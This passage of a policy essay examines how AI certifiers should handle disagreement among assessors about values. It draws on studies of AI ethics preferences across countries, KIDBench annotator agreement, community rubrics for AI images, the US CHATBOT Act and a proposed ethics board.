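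*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues against reducing diverse values to oversimplified metrics, and particularly against representing values as rankings of preferences. Suppose one group defends free speech because open debate helps people find the truth, and another wants to limit harmful speech to protect human dignity. Each group can answer the other's reasons, and either might change its mind. A system that records only which option each group ranks higher makes the dispute look like a difference in taste.

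A six-to-four split between assessors means little without the reasons for their scores. Edelman and colleagues point out that preferences mix values with impulses, addiction and social pressure. Scores similarly mix values with slips and misread instructions, so a certifier that wants to preserve disagreements about values first has to remove those caused by mistakes.

### The argument for one verdict

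People who face a fine or the loss of a certificate deserve the same treatment whoever assesses them. Suppose the certifier gives each product to one assessor from a large pool, 60% of whom would pass the study app. Two identical apps would then receive different verdicts 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Panels of three that decide by majority would reduce this only to 46%. A company that failed could fairly complain that a rival with the same design had passed, and the privacy of teenagers' conversations would depend on which assessors happened to review their app.

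This argument is strong, but it conflicts with the first less than it seems to. The first is an objection to hiding a choice, and the second is an objection to making that choice again for each applicant. A certifier could meet both objections by deciding the question once, publishing the decision with the best argument against it, and applying it to everyone. The certifier would still need to know who has the right to decide. Equal treatment also matters less when nobody faces a penalty, so a magazine that reviews study apps can print both opinions.

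### Differences between countries and within them

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much people value the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues found in AI guidelines. They recruited 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each participant imagined using AI for medical care, a bank loan or education, and chose between two systems 11 times. Each system came with four of the principles, such as "designed to be fair in operation". The researchers used these choices to estimate a weight for each principle.

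Overall, privacy had the highest weight, followed by fairness and transparency, while sustainability and solidarity had the lowest. But the order varied by country: Australians put privacy first and avoiding harm second, while participants in China put fairness first, transparency second and avoiding harm seventh. The study estimates that about 60% of Australians would choose a system that offered privacy over an otherwise identical one that offered solidarity, compared with 52% of participants in China.

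Some of that gap may not reflect a difference in values. Participants in China had lower weights for most of the principles and came from a different survey panel, so they may have chosen less decisively. That would affect the order of the principles less than their weights.

The researchers then sorted participants by their choices alone and found four groups:

| Group | Share of participants | What they valued |
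|---|---|---|
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | Responsibility, and little else |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | Nearly all the principles, to a moderate degree |
| Privacy-centric | 13% | Privacy, far above the rest |
| Safety-conscious | 8% | Avoiding harm, far above the rest |

These groups explained the choices better than country and type of use did. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no single approach to AI ethics will satisfy everyone. That seems right, but the weights measure what people want as customers, not what other people are owed. Sustainability and solidarity mostly benefit people other than the user, so their low weights are a poor reason for an assessor to ignore them.

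A second study, *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026), asked people to judge actual answers to children. It introduced KIDBench, which tests how well chatbots respond to children aged 7 to 11. One of its scores, cultural alignment, measures how well an answer fits the family roles, privacy norms and ways of seeking help in the child's country. For each of four countries, three country-matched annotators compared the same 50 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which answer. They could prefer either answer or declare a tie.

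The table shows how often two annotators for the same country agreed. The chance figures come from how often each annotator chose each option.

| Country | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa (average pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 62.0% | 46% | 0.29 |
| Pakistan | 60.0% | 52% | 0.17 |
| India | 48.0% | 39% | 0.15 |
| Nigeria | 33.3% | 28% | 0.08 |

Arif and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that there are real differences within countries and no "single cultural gold standard". The figures are consistent with that interpretation but do not establish it. One annotator for Nigeria called 64% of the pairs a tie and another only 4%, which may reflect how readily each person calls a tie. Nobody judged the same pair twice, so it is unclear whether the judgments reflect stable values or passing impressions.

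The study's model judge also scored cultural alignment, and it gave every model its highest score for Nigeria, where the human annotators agreed least. Anyone who saw only those scores might assume that cultural fit was easiest to judge there. The judge applied rules for each country that the researchers had written from public sources, including UNICEF and the Pew Research Center. The researchers checked that no rule overrode basic protections for children, but the annotators' disagreement suggests that many people in each country would have written different rules.

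### Misreadings that look like differences in values

Some disagreements between groups disappear once someone explains what a criterion means. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 27 people from three communities: blind and partially sighted people in the UK, and residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Participants discussed what makes an AI-generated image of a familiar object appropriate, and the researchers turned their answers into yes-or-no criteria. For example, a picture of a guide cane has to show a tip at the bottom and some white sections.

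One criterion for the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, rules out "heavy embellishment". The researcher who had run the workshops knew that participants accepted a patterned gold border and objected only to extra decoration on the body of the saree. A colleague who had not taken part thought the criterion ruled out all embellishment. When both applied the criterion to 50 images, they agreed on only 58% of them.

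Preserving this disagreement would be a mistake. One more sentence in the rubric would probably have resolved most of it, since the colleague was not arguing that sarees should be plainer. A certifier can test for such cases by explaining the intended meaning to both assessors and asking them to score again. If they still disagree and each can give a reason, they may hold different values.

For 33% of the workshop images, the participants also disagreed among themselves about whether the image was acceptable. For instance, some accepted a guide cane with red reflective tape and others did not. Such tape often signals that the user is deaf as well as blind. The researchers left highly contested criteria out of the rubrics, so an image with red tape can pass. In effect, they sided with the participants who accepted the tape, but the rubric doesn't record the disagreement. Johnson and colleagues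 acknowledge that leaving out contested criteria risks reproducing dominant views.

The communities had more authority where their members agreed. Many braille notetakers (portable devices for reading and writing braille) have a QWERTY keyboard, but blind participants consistently preferred images with a braille keyboard, because it emphasises tactile culture and supports their campaign for investment in accessible technology. They have a good claim to decide this because the images represent their community. But the researchers recruited small groups through their own networks, so even unanimous agreement in a workshop doesn't show that all blind people agree.

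### The dispute over the CHATBOT Act

The US Congress is considering how far parents should control teenagers' use of chatbots, a question much like the one about the study app. On 28 April, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the CHATBOT Act (*Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act*, 2026). The bill would require companies to offer "family accounts", through which parents manage a child's access.

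According to *Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill to Protect Kids on AI Chatbot Platforms*, from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, children under 13 would need such an account. Teenagers would not, but without one their safety settings would stay at the most protective level. Companies would also need verifiable parental consent before any minor could create an account, and would have to give parents tools to monitor chatbot use, according to a summary from the Senate Commerce Committee (2026).

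The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, opposes the CHATBOT Act. In the EFF's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) agrees that Congress should examine how minors use AI, but calls the bill a "one-size-fits-all mandate". Supporters say it would put "parents, not Big Tech, in charge", in the words of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. The committee approved the bill unanimously.

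Each side is right about a different choice. Parents with a family account could presumably relax the default settings, so two families could raise their children differently. But no family could let a 16-year-old sign up without a parent's consent. Parents who wanted looser settings for a teenager would also have to link the accounts, even if they didn't want to monitor anything. The bill therefore lets families differ in how strict they are, but requires parents rather than teenagers to make that decision.

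Elected legislators have a stronger claim than a certifier to settle such a question. Committee staff said they had drawn on hearings and input from parents' advocates, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). But the teenagers who would live with the settings cannot vote.

Leaving the question to the states would preserve real differences in values between them, but identical chatbots would then be judged differently in different states. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children well.

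### An independent ethics board

When no legislature has settled a question, a certifier could refer it to a board like the one Taddeo and colleagues designed for military AI. They think it would also suit health care and the courts. The board would be independent of the institution whose principles it interprets, partly to prevent what they call ethics devolution, in which an institution leaves hard moral choices to employees who lack the expertise or resources to make them. Its members would include experts in AI, ethics and law, and representatives of the armed forces, technology suppliers, civil society and organisations such as the Red Cross.

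In the first of three steps, the board maps the system's life from procurement to retirement, listing who is accountable at each stage and which ethical risks can arise there. The map needs enough stages to show the risks, but not so many that the guidance becomes unwieldy.

The second step is to interpret each principle according to its purpose, as courts often interpret treaties, and derive requirements that a project must meet before moving to the next stage. For example, under the UK Ministry of Defence's principle that AI should be "human-centric", a project would need an analysis of the ethical risks and an effective plan to reduce them before procurement ends.

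In the third step, the board decides which principle takes priority when two conflict, and under what conditions. It can express this as a tolerance threshold, which sets how strictly a project must meet a requirement. For example, a supplier that reveals little about its system creates a risk that nobody can be held responsible for errors. The board might tolerate some of this risk in software that manages supplies, but almost none in a weapon.

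Taddeo and colleagues want members to make these decisions using the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's method of discourse ethics. Each member argues for a position, considers the others' interests, and looks for a rule whose effects everyone could accept as fair. This gives the people affected more power than a consultation, in which experts hear their views and then do the ethical analysis without them.

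Nobody has tested the method with a real board. The paper uses hypothetical requirements and leaves open how to put the method into practice. British defence research funds paid for the work, and Taddeo sits on the Ministry of Defence's ethics advisory board, so she knows such boards well but is not a neutral judge of their value.

The bigger problem is that discussion may not produce agreement. If fairness or wellbeing is an essentially contested concept in Gallie's sense, reasonable members could argue for years without agreeing. Taddeo and colleagues mention a rival view, that a decision is justified by the democratic process behind it rather than by consensus. On that view, a deadlocked board could vote, but its authority would then depend heavily on who had chosen its members. The board should at least publish the minority's reasons, so that a later board can reconsider them.

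### Four options and a yes-or-no decision

If a school has to decide whether to give the study app to all its pupils, any method for preserving disagreement between assessors must still lead to a yes or a no.

| Option | Result for the study app | The remaining value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Report the spread of verdicts | Six pass, four fail | How many passes are enough |
| Score by group | Parents and teenagers disagree | Whose score counts |
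| Have a legitimate body settle the question first | Fail, under the rule described below | None for the assessor on this question |
| Allow a declared range of readings | Pass, under the range described below | What falls outside the range |

Reporting the spread is honest and takes little effort, and it is especially useful if the report includes the assessors' reasons. But the school still needs a rule for turning the spread into a decision. The app passes if a simple majority is enough but fails if the school requires two-thirds. The person who chooses the rule therefore settles the dispute, perhaps without thinking about privacy.

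Scores by group can show disagreement that an overall figure hides. Suppose five of the ten assessors are parents, who all pass the app, and five are 17-year-olds, only one of whom does. The app passes by six to four, although four of the five 17-year-olds, whose conversations it reports, reject it. The school could require a majority in each group, but that would give each group a veto, which is also a decision about whose interests count.

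A group score is useful only if the group's members have something in common. On the KIDBench figures, a single score for Nigeria would mostly average three people's personal opinions. Carroll and colleagues' results also suggest that nationality is a rough guide to what someone values. Grouping people by how a product affects them, as with parents and teenagers here, is easier to defend.

If a board settles the question first, assessors can reach the same verdict without sharing the same values. Suppose the board rules that an app may send topic lists to the parents of 13- to 15-year-olds, but needs the teenager's agreement from age 16. The study app fails because users aged 16 and over cannot refuse. All ten assessors should be able to confirm this from the settings, including the six who would have preferred to pass it. This option best ensures equal treatment, so it suits fines, bans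 and certificates that a company needs in order to sell. However, a bad ruling affects every product until the board revises it.

With a declared range, the certifier accepts more than one reading and requires each company to state which it follows. An app could keep conversations private or share topics with parents, as long as teenagers know which it does. The study app would pass, with "shares topics with parents" on its certificate. A family or school with different values could choose another product. This works well when the people who bear the consequences make the choice, but less well here, because the school would choose for the pupils.

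A range also needs firm limits. Arif and colleagues examined 65 chatbot answers to children's questions in which a parent or relative might have been causing harm. Of these answers, 24.6% recommended turning to a parent or family member without qualification, and only 30.8% explicitly suggested an adult who was not involved. A certifier could accept different customs about asking one's family for help and still fail a chatbot that sends a child back to the person who may be hurting them.
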